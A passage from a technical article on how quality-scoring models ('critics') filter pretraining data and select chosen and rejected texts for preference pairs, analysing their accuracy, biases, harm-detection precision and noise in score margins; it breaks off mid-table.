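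One solution is to score a document in pieces. In *Edu-QuRating*, the critic scores every 512-token chunk, and the document gets the average. For a later critic that rates PDF documents, Hugging Face's code scores one chunk from the top of a long document and one from the bottom, skips the middle, and takes the higher score. Chunks scoring 4, 4 and 1 would give 3 by the first method and 4 by the second. Taking the maximum keeps a list of references at the end from lowering a good paper's score, but it also gives a high score to a document that is good at only one end.

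Neither method can catch a fault that depends on two distant passages, such as a conclusion that contradicts the introduction.

### propella-1 and the form with 18 fields

The third design is a small generative model, which writes its ratings as text. Its input is a short instruction followed by the document, and its output is a structured record with a value for every property. Training uses the loss for ordinary language models, applied to the teacher's record:

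L = −Σ log p(yₜ | d, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the record, and the model predicts it from the document d and the tokens before it. *Essential-Web v1.0* uses a half-billion-parameter critic of this type.

propella-1, the family of critics from Idahl and colleagues, has versions with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 18 properties range from writing quality and depth of reasoning to commercial bias and the presence of personal information. The team spent about two weeks on the rubric, which runs to some 8,000 words and includes borderline examples and decision trees. The teachers needed a prompt of about 14,000 tokens to apply it. After training, the critics need only about 800 tokens, which list the properties and their permitted values. General-purpose models did worse with this short prompt than with the full rubric, so the critics must have absorbed much of the missing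 detail from the training examples.

propella-1 accepts up to 64,000 tokens, enough for almost any web page. Software restricts its output to the permitted values, so every record is valid, though the ratings in it may be wrong. Most properties have only four or five levels, so many documents tie, and a developer building contrastive pairs would have to work out finer scores from the probability of each level.

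Idahl and colleagues tested the critics on 3,000 documents. They used weighted kappa for the 11 properties with ordered levels, F1 for the one yes-or-no property, and the overlap between two sets of labels for the five properties that allow several labels at once. They left out the remaining property, a one-sentence description. The overall score is an average over the 17 properties:

overall = (11 × mean kappa + F1 + 5 × mean overlap)/17

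The smallest critic scored 0.729 and the largest 0.779. The score combines three measures, so 0.779 doesn't mean that 78% of the ratings were right. The largest critic beat Gemini-3-Flash, a much bigger model that had the whole rubric in its prompt.

The reference ratings came from Gemini-3-Pro, not from people. Several other large models labelled the training documents, and all these models may make similar mistakes. If they all mistook formal prose for careful reasoning, a critic that copied the mistake would score higher than one that avoided it. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that they have yet to test whether filtering with propella-1 improves a language model.

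### A chain of Turkish classifiers

In *MoganBert-TR*, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) combined two of these designs because neither was good enough alone. They wanted to remove gambling, advertising and search-engine spam from Turkish web text, and much of the spam was grammatical. A large language model rated about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5, and a fastText classifier trained on those ratings reached about 54% accuracy.

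A Turkish version of BERT, a widely used encoder, did better with the same labels. It predicted the exact score 70.7% of the time and came within one point 93.9% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because web pages tend to score low on such scales. On FineWeb-Edu's test pages, a critic that gave every page a 1 would be within one point of the teacher's score 91% of the time.

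BERT processed only about 96 documents per second, too slow for the whole corpus. The team ran it on part of the corpus and trained a new fastText classifier on BERT's roughly 480,000 keep-or-discard decisions. The classifier matched BERT's decisions on 94.4% of new documents and processed about 8,880 documents per second, about 90 times as fast as BERT.

The 54%, 71% and 94% figures aren't directly comparable. The first two measure how often a classifier picks the right one of six scores. The last measures agreement with BERT on a choice between two options, which is much easier. The second fastText classifier also had 80 times as many labels as the first, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the increase came from the extra data and how much from the simpler task.

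Yılmaz and colleagues describe the speed-up as having no loss of accuracy, but agreement with BERT can't establish that. Suppose, for illustration, that BERT's decisions are right 85% of the time; measuring the real figure would require human ratings. The fastText classifier differs from BERT on 5.6% of documents, so its accuracy could range from 79.4%, if BERT is right in all those cases, to 90.6%, if BERT is wrong in all of them. It is probably below 85%, because a simpler model trained on BERT's decisions also learns BERT's mistakes. The language model's original 6,000 ratings could also be wrong.

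The method is still good for a language with no ready-made quality classifier. Testing every model in the chain against a few hundred human keep-or-discard labels would show where the errors arise.

### Critics that explain their scores

A generative critic can write a justification along with its score. In *WritingBench*, Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on 50,000 examples to rate answers to writing tasks. A large model first writes five criteria for each task, and the critic then scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion and gives a reason. Five trained annotators compared pairs of answers on 300 tasks. The critic's preferences matched theirs 83% of the time, compared with 79% for ChatGPT-4o and 87% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet using the same kind of criteria.

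The critic's input is capped at 2,048 tokens, although the models in the benchmark may write up to 16,000. The end of a long story might therefore not affect its score.

Wu and colleagues also used the critic as a filter. They kept the higher-scoring half of 24,000 training examples and trained two models on it. Both models scored 8.49, against 8.46 and 8.45 when trained on all the examples. The differences are tiny, and the same critic selected the data and graded the results. The experiment does show that half the data was enough, but without a comparison against a random half, it doesn't show that the critic's selection was the reason.

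The justifications in these two projects may improve the scores less than readers would expect. A language model writes from left to right, so a reason that comes after the score can't change it. *CriticGen* gives the score first, then the reason, a suggestion and a rewritten answer. Wu and colleagues' scoring format also puts the score before the reason. FineWeb-Edu's teacher, by contrast, wrote the justification before the total.

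*CriticGen* tests what each part of the training text adds, using a 4-billion-parameter model. When the model was trained on all four parts, its scores had a correlation of 0.941 with the reference scores. This fell to 0.932 without the reasons and 0.930 without the suggestions. The effect on rewriting was much larger. The model trained on all four parts improved 74% of answers, compared with 60% without the reasons and 62% without the suggestions. This makes sense, because the reason and the suggestion come before the rewrite and can guide it. However, GPT-5 judged the improvements and had also written the training examples.

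The correlations also overstate how well the small model reproduces the scores. The researchers kept an example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it the same score as GPT-5, which removed the doubtful cases from both the training set and the test set.

Generating text takes more compute than generating a number. A propella-1 record covers all 18 properties of a document in about 145 tokens on average, and Idahl and colleagues removed the spaces from the records to save tokens. Adding a 100-word justification would roughly double the output. Over a billion documents, the justifications would add 100 billion words that hardly anyone would read. It seems more sensible to score the corpus with numbers alone and request critiques only for documents that somebody will inspect or rewrite.

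### Setting the threshold and scoring the corpus

The choice of threshold depends partly on how much text a developer is willing to discard. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, a threshold of 2 leaves 31.6 billion tokens, 3 leaves 15.2 billion and 4 leaves 2.7 billion. *IMU-1* (2026) uses a different threshold for each source and raises them during training, from 3.7 to 4.25 for mathematical pages and from 1.75 to 2.4 for PDF documents. The same score presumably doesn't indicate the same quality in both sources.

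It also matters whether letting in unsuitable text is worse than discarding suitable text. Li and colleagues chose strict filters to keep out anything above a fifth-grade level. On two sets of texts with known grade levels, the filters let through almost nothing too advanced, but they also discarded about 60% of the suitable texts.

Published results for FineWeb-Edu show how the critic compares with its teacher at a threshold of 3. The teacher scored 4,339 of the test pages 3 or higher, and the critic kept 62% of them. Of the pages the critic kept, the teacher had scored 24% below 3. The critic's F1 for pages worth keeping is therefore 68%, well below the 82% that Hugging Face reports. The 82% is probably an average of this F1 and the F1 for dropping pages, which is 97%. Most pages are easy to reject, so this average can be high even when the critic misses many good pages.

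Once the threshold is set, the critic runs over the whole corpus. Godey and colleagues needed about 2,800 GPU-hours for 6.5 billion English documents, or 0.4 GPU-hours per million. propella-1's largest version needs about 10 GPU-hours per million, so it would take roughly 67,000 GPU-hours to process the same documents. The two projects used different chips, and propella-1 processes whole documents and returns 18 ratings instead of one. Its smallest version has less than a sixth of the largest version's parameters but still needs 7 GPU-hours per million documents, only about a third less.

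### Testing a critic three ways

The easiest way to test a critic is to measure its agreement with held-back labels. Reflection's labels came from a prompted language model, which the team calls the judge. Reflection also used a small set of difficult, hand-picked pages and an experiment in which it trained language models on the selected data. On the difficult pages, the judge's verdicts agreed with the known answers at a kappa of 0.82.

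Two of the tests use AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good page scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ranking test compares how each critic orders about 100 pages with the result of a tournament judged by another model.

| Test | DataComp-LM's fastText classifier | FineWeb-Edu's critic | Reflection's fastText classifier | Reflection's main critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
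| Judge's labels on ordinary pages (AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Difficult pages (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Ranking (Spearman correlation) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

Reflection trained its own two critics on the judge's labels, giving them an advantage over the other two, which were built to measure something else. The fairest comparison is therefore between Reflection's own two. fastText came second in every test, by a wider margin on difficult pages than on ordinary ones.

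Those difficult pages test for particular weaknesses, such as trouble with well-written documents on taboo subjects. FineWeb-Edu's critic did better than DataComp-LM's classifier on ordinary pages but was close to chance on the difficult ones. A developer could add pages that test for other known problems, such as the sensitivity to style described in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*.

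Reflection treated the training experiment as the main test, because agreement with human judgement doesn't always predict which data will train a better model. Each critic sorted the same English web corpus into quality tiers. The team then trained a series of models that saw the higher tiers more often, using the same schedule for every critic. They measured how well the models predicted other web text. Compute efficiency is the computing a baseline would need to reach the same result, divided by the computing used. With DataComp-LM's classifier as the baseline, Reflection's main critic reached 1.35, so the baseline would have needed 35% more computing. The team treats differences below 5% as noise.

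Godey and colleagues ran a simpler version, training four models with 1.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each and comparing them on five benchmarks. Training on the top tenth of documents by their critic's scores worked about as well as training on FineWeb-Edu, and both worked better than training on unfiltered text. The critic's F1 of 75% was evidently high enough to select useful data. But the researchers point to evidence that much of FineWeb-Edu's success comes from favouring the subjects that benchmarks cover, so a critic can do well in a training experiment without following its rubric closely.

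## What the scores measure and where they go wrong

Changing a single property of a text and scoring it again can show what a critic responds to. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Mateusz Klimaszewski and Piotr Andruszkiewicz changed the style by having a large language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages to read like Wikipedia articles. The model had to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length.

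FineWeb-Edu's critic gave the original pages an average score of 1.19 and the rewrites 1.49. The averages from two Nvidia critics rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. The average from FineWeb-Edu's critic also rose in each of the 26 subject areas tested.

Some pages gained far more than 0.3. A customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would get it into FineWeb-Edu. The rewrite gives the same brewing notes under an encyclopedic heading, so it's hard to see what a pupil would learn from it. A classroom exercise on binary code, which already scored 4.17, fell to 4.15.

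With FineWeb-Edu's critic, about 7% of pages rose past the threshold of 3 according to the paper's abstract, and 6% according to its main text. With the Nvidia critics, the shares were 5% and just over 7%. FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's text, so an extra 6% of pages would be a large addition.

Some of the increase may be deserved, because FineWeb-Edu's rubric rewards clear and coherent writing, and a rewrite can make a muddled page clearer. The rewriting model also broke its instructions at times, as when it added a sentence to the end of the binary code exercise recommending the exercise to educators. The researchers didn't ask people which version of each page taught more, so the 0.3-point increase may reflect both real improvement and a bias toward the style.

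Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked three master's students to check the ratings of the teacher, Llama. Llama's ratings were 0.77 points higher than the students', and the researchers conclude that many of the critics' problems come from the teacher. But the 0.77 gap isn't an estimate of Llama's average error on web pages, because the researchers picked pages whose critic scores had changed most after rewriting, then sampled evenly across Llama's score levels. Pages rated 4 or 5 are rare on the web, so this sampling gave them far more weight than usual, and Llama is more likely to have overrated these pages than most others.

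### What better benchmark results say about a filter

A critic with these faults can still select data that trains a better model. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The data-quality illusion*, looked for the reason in the older kind of quality score, which measures likeness to a reference set. They trained a classifier to tell reference texts from ordinary web pages. If such a classifier were perfect, its score for a document x would be:

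s(x) = p_ref(x)/(p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_ref(x) is how common documents like x are in the reference set, and p_web(x) is how common they are on the web. Suppose recipes make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web, while chemistry lessons make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. Recipes score 0.67 and chemistry lessons score 0.91. The filter ranks the lessons higher because they are so rare on the web, even though recipes are ten times as common in the reference set.

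The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of web pages. With most reference sets, accuracy on grade-school science questions rose as the selection became stricter. The models' predictions of the reference texts usually improved at first but then got worse, and with two of the reference sets, strict filtering led to worse predictions than no filtering. If accuracy had risen because the training data resembled the reference set, these predictions should have improved too.

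To see why, Nait Saada and colleagues sorted one reference set, a collection of scientific text, into ten parts by the classifier's own score. Stricter filtering improved the models' predictions of the top-scoring parts and made predictions of the bottom part much worse. In effect, the classifier was also filtering the reference set, favouring the text least like the ordinary web. Fine-tuning a larger model on the top-scoring tenth improved the science score, while fine-tuning on the whole set did not.

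They then compared the filter with importance sampling, a method that picks web pages to match the whole reference set. When the reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of answers written by GPT models, importance sampling gave better predictions of OpenOrca but lower benchmark scores than the filter. When the reference set was the benchmark itself, importance sampling did better on both measures.

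In another experiment, the researchers used the 20% of web pages most like OpenOrca as a new, very large reference set. A model trained directly on those pages reached 50.1% accuracy, while one trained on the top 1% of pages, as scored against the new reference set, reached 53.8%. The researchers take this as evidence that filtered text can be better than the reference text it was chosen to resemble. But the experiment also compares a loose filter with a much stricter one, and stricter filters had already done better in their earlier tests.

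The researchers conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text at scale, and that it shouldn't be expected to find a small subset of exceptionally good text. The experiments are convincing evidence that similarity to the reference set doesn't explain the gains, but they are weaker evidence for the researchers' own explanation, because benchmark scores kept rising as the filter became stricter. If the benefit came only from discarding the worst pages, the scores should have levelled off once those pages were gone.

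Nait Saada and colleagues still found that the filter reliably improves benchmark results. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports a similar benefit for scores based on FineWeb-Edu's rubric. In its comparison of models trained on 172 billion tokens of web text, those trained on filtered data did significantly better on eight common tests than those trained on a random sample.

Benchmark gains are an unreliable guide to what a score measures, because a filter may leave test questions in the training data. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark documents in a large web corpus and compared how highly four quality classifiers ranked them. They concluded that how developers train a classifier can strongly affect the risk that test questions pass the filter.

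The benefit also depends on how much compute is available. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random pool of 670 million Common Crawl tokens with five filtered versions of it, measuring how well models trained on each predicted cleaner web text, educational pages and synthetic documents. The smallest models did better with most of the filtered versions than with the full pool, however long they trained. Among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained on the unfiltered pool overtook all the others after enough passes over the data. The strictest filter left only 2.1% of the pool, about 14 million tokens, so training on it meant repeating the same text many times.

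Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering all of Common Crawl could stop being worthwhile once training uses around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which is probably far more than any training run so far. Their result is about how well models predict text, so it doesn't cover filtering out harmful documents to change a model's behaviour.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Harmful text is rare, which makes a critic's mistakes more costly. Suppose 0.1% of documents are harmful, and a critic flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million documents, 1,000 are harmful and the critic flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless documents. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, is:

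900/(900 + 9,990) = 8%

Catching every harmful document would raise the precision only to 9%. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

A developer who removes everything the critic flags loses 1% of the harmless text, which hardly matters. But if the developer used the flagged documents as the rejected texts in contrastive pairs, more than 90% of them would teach the model to avoid harmless writing.

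Minder and colleagues found even lower precision in practice. The harm critic they ran over their corpus gave about 1% of documents a 5, the most severe score. When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated 975 of these documents again, it confirmed the 5 for only 2.7% (about 26 documents) and gave 61% a 0 or 1. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, search-engine spam, source code and safety data sheets. The critic's rubric may have caused some of them, because it gives a 5 to text that discloses personal information without consent, and a registration record can include the owner's name and address.

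The other 36% of these documents got a 2, 3 or 4, so the critic was often right that there was some harm but wrong about how much. Claude may also be more lenient than GPT-4o-mini, the critic's teacher. Claude also gave a lower score to 85% of the documents the critic had rated 3 and to 98% of those it had rated 4.

Minder and colleagues accepted the critic's false alarms because they mattered little. Each one added a reflection of about 53 tokens to a harmless text, and the researchers were already adding reflections to harmless text on purpose. A harmful document that the critic missed would usually get no reflection, which they considered worse.

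The same mistakes affect the comparison with a model trained on filtered data. The filter removed much harmless text and may have left harmful text in place, so that model's weaker resistance to attacks is little evidence of how well a more accurate filter would work.

The audit can't show how much harm the critic missed, because it covered only flagged documents, those that scored 3 or higher, which make up 4.7% of the corpus. By the audit's figures, roughly 0.04% of all documents are both flagged and severe. If one in a thousand unflagged documents were also severe, the critic would have missed about 70% of the severe documents. If it were one in 100,000, the critic would have missed about 2%. Measuring missed harm requires rating documents from below the threshold, and a simple random sample would have to be very large to contain many severe ones.

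### Harmful text and text about harm

Maini and colleagues, who built this critic for Safety Pretraining, tested it on web pages that its teacher, GPT-4o-mini, had rated for harm. The critic flagged 66% of the pages rated 3 or higher. Minder and colleagues used the same threshold, so their critic may have missed about a third of what GPT-4o-mini would have flagged.

The critic's many false alarms are partly deliberate. Maini and colleagues added 9,000 texts from toxic sources, such as the forum 4chan, to 30,000 ordinary web pages. They also gave 100 times as much weight to errors on texts rated above 0 as to errors on safe texts. If one in 100 pages of a certain kind is unsafe, that page counts slightly more than the other 99 together, so the critic learns to treat every page of that kind as about 50% likely to be unsafe.

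Maini and colleagues scored their own data with both a smaller critic and Qwen 2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model that applied the rubric, and kept the higher score for each document. At a threshold of 3, the critic alone flagged 68% of the unsafe texts, Qwen alone flagged 52%, and the combination flagged 75%. At a threshold of 1, the combination flagged 95% of the texts rated 1 or higher.

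The small critic splits a long document into chunks and keeps the highest chunk score, so a false alarm in any chunk becomes a false alarm for the whole document. If each chunk independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a document with ten chunks would have a chance of almost 10%. Long documents would then look more harmful just because they have more chunks.

Some of the general-purpose models tested also overestimated danger. Llama 3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The article had jokingly described the sun as a ball of fire sending radiation at the reader.

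The rubric makes it hard to separate harmful text from text that only discusses harm. It gives 3 points for a brief mention of weapons, self-harm or crime, so a news report or a page on suicide prevention could count as harmful even if the critic followed the rubric perfectly.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) bases its labels on this distinction. Its critic, HarmFormer, labels a page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. A topical page discusses the harm neutrally, while a toxic page promotes it. In a sample of a million pages from FineWeb, the paper's teacher model labelled 3.9% as toxic and 10.6% as topical, so a filter that couldn't tell them apart would discard almost three topical pages for every toxic one.

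HarmFormer has 149 million parameters and reads the first 1,024 tokens of a page. It was trained on labels from GPT-4 Omni, whose prompt the team had refined against pages labelled by two experts. On test pages, 88% of those HarmFormer labelled toxic had the same label from GPT-4 Omni, and HarmFormer detected 81% of the pages GPT-4 Omni labelled toxic. It detected 88% of the toxic pages for sexual content, but only 44% for hate and violence.

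Many of HarmFormer's false alarms were news reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them. The teacher model also made errors on these pages, and it found 61% of the pages that experts judged to promote hate or violence. Mendu and colleagues attribute some of HarmFormer's errors to the teacher's faulty labels. The topical label makes the task clearer, but a small critic may still be unable to do it when intent is hard to judge.

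HarmFormer's 88% precision and the 2.7% from Minder's audit aren't comparable. Mendu and colleagues removed many safe pages to balance their data, so toxic pages are more common in the test set than on the web. If a third of the test pages were toxic, the reported results would imply that HarmFormer flags 5.5% of the non-toxic pages. On Common Crawl, where the teacher labelled 4.1% of pages as toxic, the same error rates would give a precision of about 39%. That is still far better than 2.7%, but Minder and colleagues used a different model and were checking for the most severe level of harm.

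### Random error, constant bias and feature bias

These mistakes are of different kinds, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another. A simple model separates them:

s(d) = q(d) + c + b × f(d) + e(d)

Here q(d) is the score that careful readers would agree on for document d. The bias c is the same for every document. The feature f(d) is something that shouldn't affect the score, for example 1 if the text is in Wikipedia style and 0 otherwise, and b is the number of points the critic wrongly adds for it. The random error e(d) varies between documents and averages zero. If the Wikipedia rewrites had changed only style, b would be 0.3 for FineWeb-Edu's critic.

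Under this model, when a developer scores a text before and after an edit, the constant bias cancels out of the difference between the two scores. Feature bias cancels only if the edit doesn't change the feature, and a rewrite usually changes style or length.

| Error | More labels from the same teacher | A better teacher | Recalibration with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Averages out random mistakes in the labels | Helps if its labels are less noisy | Can't tell which documents are wrong |
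| Constant bias | No help | Helps if its average is closer to people's | Removes it |
| Feature bias | No help if the new labels have the same bias | Removes the part that comes from the teacher | Helps only if it takes the feature into account |

More labels can't remove all random error. A fastText critic ignores most word order, so it will still confuse some good and bad explanations. A larger critic may then help more than extra labels. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, doubling the size of a classifier that detects medical text raised its F1 from 0.885 to 0.894.

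Recalibration means adjusting the scores to match a sample of human ratings. If people rated a random sample of pages and the critic's scores averaged half a point too high, the developer could subtract 0.5 from every score or raise the threshold from 3 to 3.5. Neither changes the order of the documents, so if a good lesson in plain prose and a weak one in Wikipedia style both score 3, they will still tie. A separate correction for each style could break the tie, but the developer would first have to identify the styles and measure the bias in each. Statistical methods can also correct the average over many documents without correcting any individual score.

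More labels can make feature bias worse, because the critic learns the teacher's preferences more exactly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes its labels as "noisy in systematic ways" and trains only a simple final layer on top of a fixed model, partly to make the classifier less likely to copy accidental patterns in the labels.

Feature bias can also come from the choice of training texts, even when every label is right. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained to recognise them gave higher scores to short documents. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca texts didn't remove this preference. It disappeared only when the team chose ordinary web pages of similar length for the comparison. A better teacher would have made no difference, because the labels only recorded which collection each text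 came from.

Scores can be biased against long texts or toward them. *Penalizing Length* (2025) investigates whether a model that scores machine translations marks down long ones because its training data contained too few long translations without errors. The paper also cites evidence that language models acting as annotators can favor longer answers of equal quality. Developers therefore need to check both the annotating model and the training sample for length bias.

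For style, the equivalent of matching lengths is to train on several versions of the same content. *Style or Content?* (2026) tested this with classifiers that identify the style of a text. When each style came with its own content, a classifier could succeed by recognising the content. The more content the styles shared, the harder it was to recover the content from the classifier's internal representation of a text. A data critic should instead judge content and mostly ignore style, so a developer could try training it on both the original and the Wikipedia version of each page, with the same label for both. People would first have to confirm that the rewrite hadn't improved the page, or the critic would learn to ignore real improvements.

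Subject bias is harder to identify. FineWeb-Edu's critic gives science pages some of its highest scores, but a rubric about teaching probably should favour science over shopping. The part of the score gap between them that the rubric justifies belongs to q(d), and the rest is bias. Comparing average scores can't separate the two. The developer would need people to rate pages from both subjects by the same rubric, then check whether the critic overrates one subject more than the other.

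## Building pairs by choosing among scored examples

Unlike filtering, which uses one score at a time, building a contrastive pair depends on the difference between two scores. The simplest method is to score several texts on the same prompt or subject, then pick a better one as the chosen text and a worse one as the rejected text. The developer then drops pairs whose order is doubtful or whose texts differ in some irrelevant way.

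Preference tuning never uses the rubric, so the model can learn from any difference between the chosen text and the rejected one. The two texts must therefore share a prompt or subject. If the chosen text is about volcanoes and the rejected one is an ad for shoes, the model may learn to prefer volcanoes. If both texts are about volcanoes, quality accounts for more of the difference between them.

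A developer can easily get several answers to one prompt by running a model many times. To pair web documents, the developer has to group pages by subject or write prompts for them. The projects below all built pairs of answers and scored the answers by prompting a language model instead of training a small critic. Their selection rules would work equally well with a critic's scores.

### Growing pairs from documents

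*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes POP, a method that turns pretraining documents into pairs. One model with 7 billion parameters does every step. For health questions, the model starts from a medical article and writes a question that the article can answer, along with a reference answer. It then answers the question 32 times without seeing the article.

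Next, the model writes a rubric of up to five criteria for that question. This time its input includes the article, the reference answer and some of the 32 answers. Each criterion has a weight and, where possible, a correct answer taken from the article. The model grades every answer 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, and the weighted average of these grades is the answer's score.

The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen text, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected text. Huang and colleagues drop the pair if the scores are equal or if the answers differ by more than 100 words. They started with 4,096 health questions, and 1,381 passed all the checks. The chosen answers averaged 1.78 out of 2, and the rejected ones averaged 0.45.

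A model that grades its own answers may reward its own mistakes. The article reduces this risk, because the model can check an answer against facts it didn't have when it wrote the answer. The effect was modest, though. A stronger model agreed with the order of 85% of the pairs when the rubric drew on the article, and 82% when it didn't.

POP's pairs never include the article, so they teach a model to answer questions about medicine rather than to write better articles.

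### Rules for picking the two texts

The invented rubric for ten-year-olds shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a developer has scored five pages about volcanoes, including the tour operator's page and the rival that gets the source of lava wrong:

| Page | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness | Focus | Average | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 | 1,400 |
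| Tour operator | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.25 | 600 |
| Rival | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 | 650 |
| School | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 | 520 |
| Hotel advert | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 150 |

Pairing the highest-scoring text with the lowest puts the museum's page above the hotel advert by a margin of 2.75. The order is almost certainly right, but the museum's page is nine times as long, so a model could learn from this pair to write more. With POP's 100-word limit, the only pair left with unequal scores is the tour operator over the school. Its margin is just 0.5, which could easily be scoring error. If the developer also required a margin of at least 1, no pair would remain.

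The most useful pair for teaching accuracy is probably the one with the tour operator's page as the chosen text and the rival's as the rejected text. The two pages are about equally long and clear, but the rival's teaches children something false. Their average scores are the same, so any rule based only on the average misses this pair. A developer would find it by looking for a rejected text with a definite flaw.

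Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, use such a rule for answers to questions about images. Each question has its own checklist of essential and additional criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. A judge model gives each answer no credit, half credit or full credit on every criterion. The team runs the judge three times, takes the median for each criterion, and adds up the weighted credits. It samples 32 answers per question from the model it wants to train, then applies five rules:

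- The chosen answer must get full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one half credit.
- The rejected answer must get no credit on at least one essential criterion, or half credit on at least two.
- The total scores must differ by at least 5 points.
- From the pairs that qualify, the team keeps the four with the widest margins for each question.
- No answer may appear in more than two pairs.

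The requirement for the chosen answer prevents the best of 32 poor answers from becoming an example to imitate. The requirement for the rejected answer prevents good answers from being used as bad examples just because they scored lower than excellent ones. Without the limit on reuse, the four pairs with the widest margins would often share the same very good or very bad answer.

Yu and colleagues tested these rules by changing them and retraining. With all the rules in place, the model scored 61.0 on their own benchmark. Dropping the distinction between essential and additional criteria, and with it the requirements for the chosen and rejected answers, lowered the score to 58.4. Dropping the limit on reuse lowered it to 59.3. Picking qualifying pairs at random instead of by widest margin gave 60.8. That difference is small enough to be chance, since the team reports only one result per variant.

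The team also compared its rubric with a simpler test of whether the final answer was correct. On three public benchmarks, training on pairs selected by that test lowered the model's average score from 81.1 to 75.8, while training on pairs selected with the rubric raised it to 82.7. An answer can reach the right result through bad reasoning, so a test of the result alone may make a badly reasoned answer the chosen example in a pair.

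A developer can also look for the narrowest acceptable margin. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, wanted a model to choose between comforting, challenging and practical advice as human advisers do. They rated each reply on how comforting it was and how well it supported the person's own judgement and grasp of reality. The chosen reply was the candidate closest to a human adviser's on these two scales. The rejected reply had to be no closer on either scale and at least 2 points further away in total.

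Among the replies that met this condition, Kumar and colleagues chose the nearest one as the rejected text, so it was close to acceptable. Each situation had only six candidate replies, and in 4,685 of 6,610 situations none qualified, so the rule discarded most of the data.

### A quarter of a million easy pairs

In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe building pairs for Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss research institutions. They had 24 models, ranging from half a billion to 675 billion parameters, answer every prompt. A large Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team averaged the four ratings and paired the best answer with the worst.

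This produced 245,898 pairs with a mean margin of 3.77 out of a possible 4. The chosen answers averaged 4.90 and the rejected ones 1.13. Nearly 97% of the rejected answers scored below 2, and half scored 1.003 or less.

Few of these pairs can be in the wrong order, so they give a clear signal about basic competence, such as following the instruction and not making things up. They contain very little about the difference between a good answer and an excellent one, because the rejected answer scored 4 or more in only 1,032 pairs (0.4%).

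These pairs also do little to separate the four criteria. By the judge's rubric, an answer that scores 1 on everything is irrelevant, entirely unreliable and confidently wrong. Comparing it with an answer that scores 5 on everything doesn't show whether truthfulness matters more than helpfulness, or what to do when the two conflict. Across all 6.2 million rated answers, the correlations between the four ratings ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. Part of this correlation comes from mixing strong and weak models. In a similar dataset, the correlations fell to between 0.64 and 0.75 after the team removed the effects of the prompt and the answering model.

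The chosen and rejected answers also tend to come from different models. Three small models supplied 73% of the rejected answers and about 1% of the chosen ones, and one of them, EuroLLM-1.7B, supplied 37.5% of the rejected answers alone. Qwen models supplied 76% of the chosen answers. A model trained on these pairs could therefore do better on the training objective by sounding more like Qwen and less like EuroLLM, even if its answers didn't improve. The judge also wrote 21.6% of the chosen answers, and Xu and colleagues say they can't rule out that it favoured its own writing.

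Only the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters, trained on this fixed set. Both Apertus models also trained on pairs that matched the best of their own 8 or 12 answers to a prompt against the worst. The answers in each pair come from one model at one moment, so the contrasts are probably much finer than in the fixed set. Knowing that the pairs are in the right order doesn't tell us whether wide margins make for better training.

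### How noise shrinks a margin

Every score contains some random error, so part of any margin is luck. Suppose the true quality of the candidate texts has variance t², and the critic adds an independent error with variance e² to each score. For two texts picked at random, the true difference has variance 2t² and the difference between the errors has variance 2e². The measured margin is the sum of these two differences, so the share of its variance that reflects real quality is:

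r = 2t²/(2t² + 2e²) = t²/(t² + e²)

If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, a measured margin of m corresponds to an average true difference of r × m. When t and e are equal, r is 0.5, so the true difference is on average half the measured margin.

The true difference varies around that average with a variance of 2re². The chance that the chosen text really is better is therefore:

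P(right order) = Φ(m√r/(e√2))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. With t = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Measured margin | Average true difference, e = 1 | Right order, e = 1 | Average true difference, e = 0.5 | Right order, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
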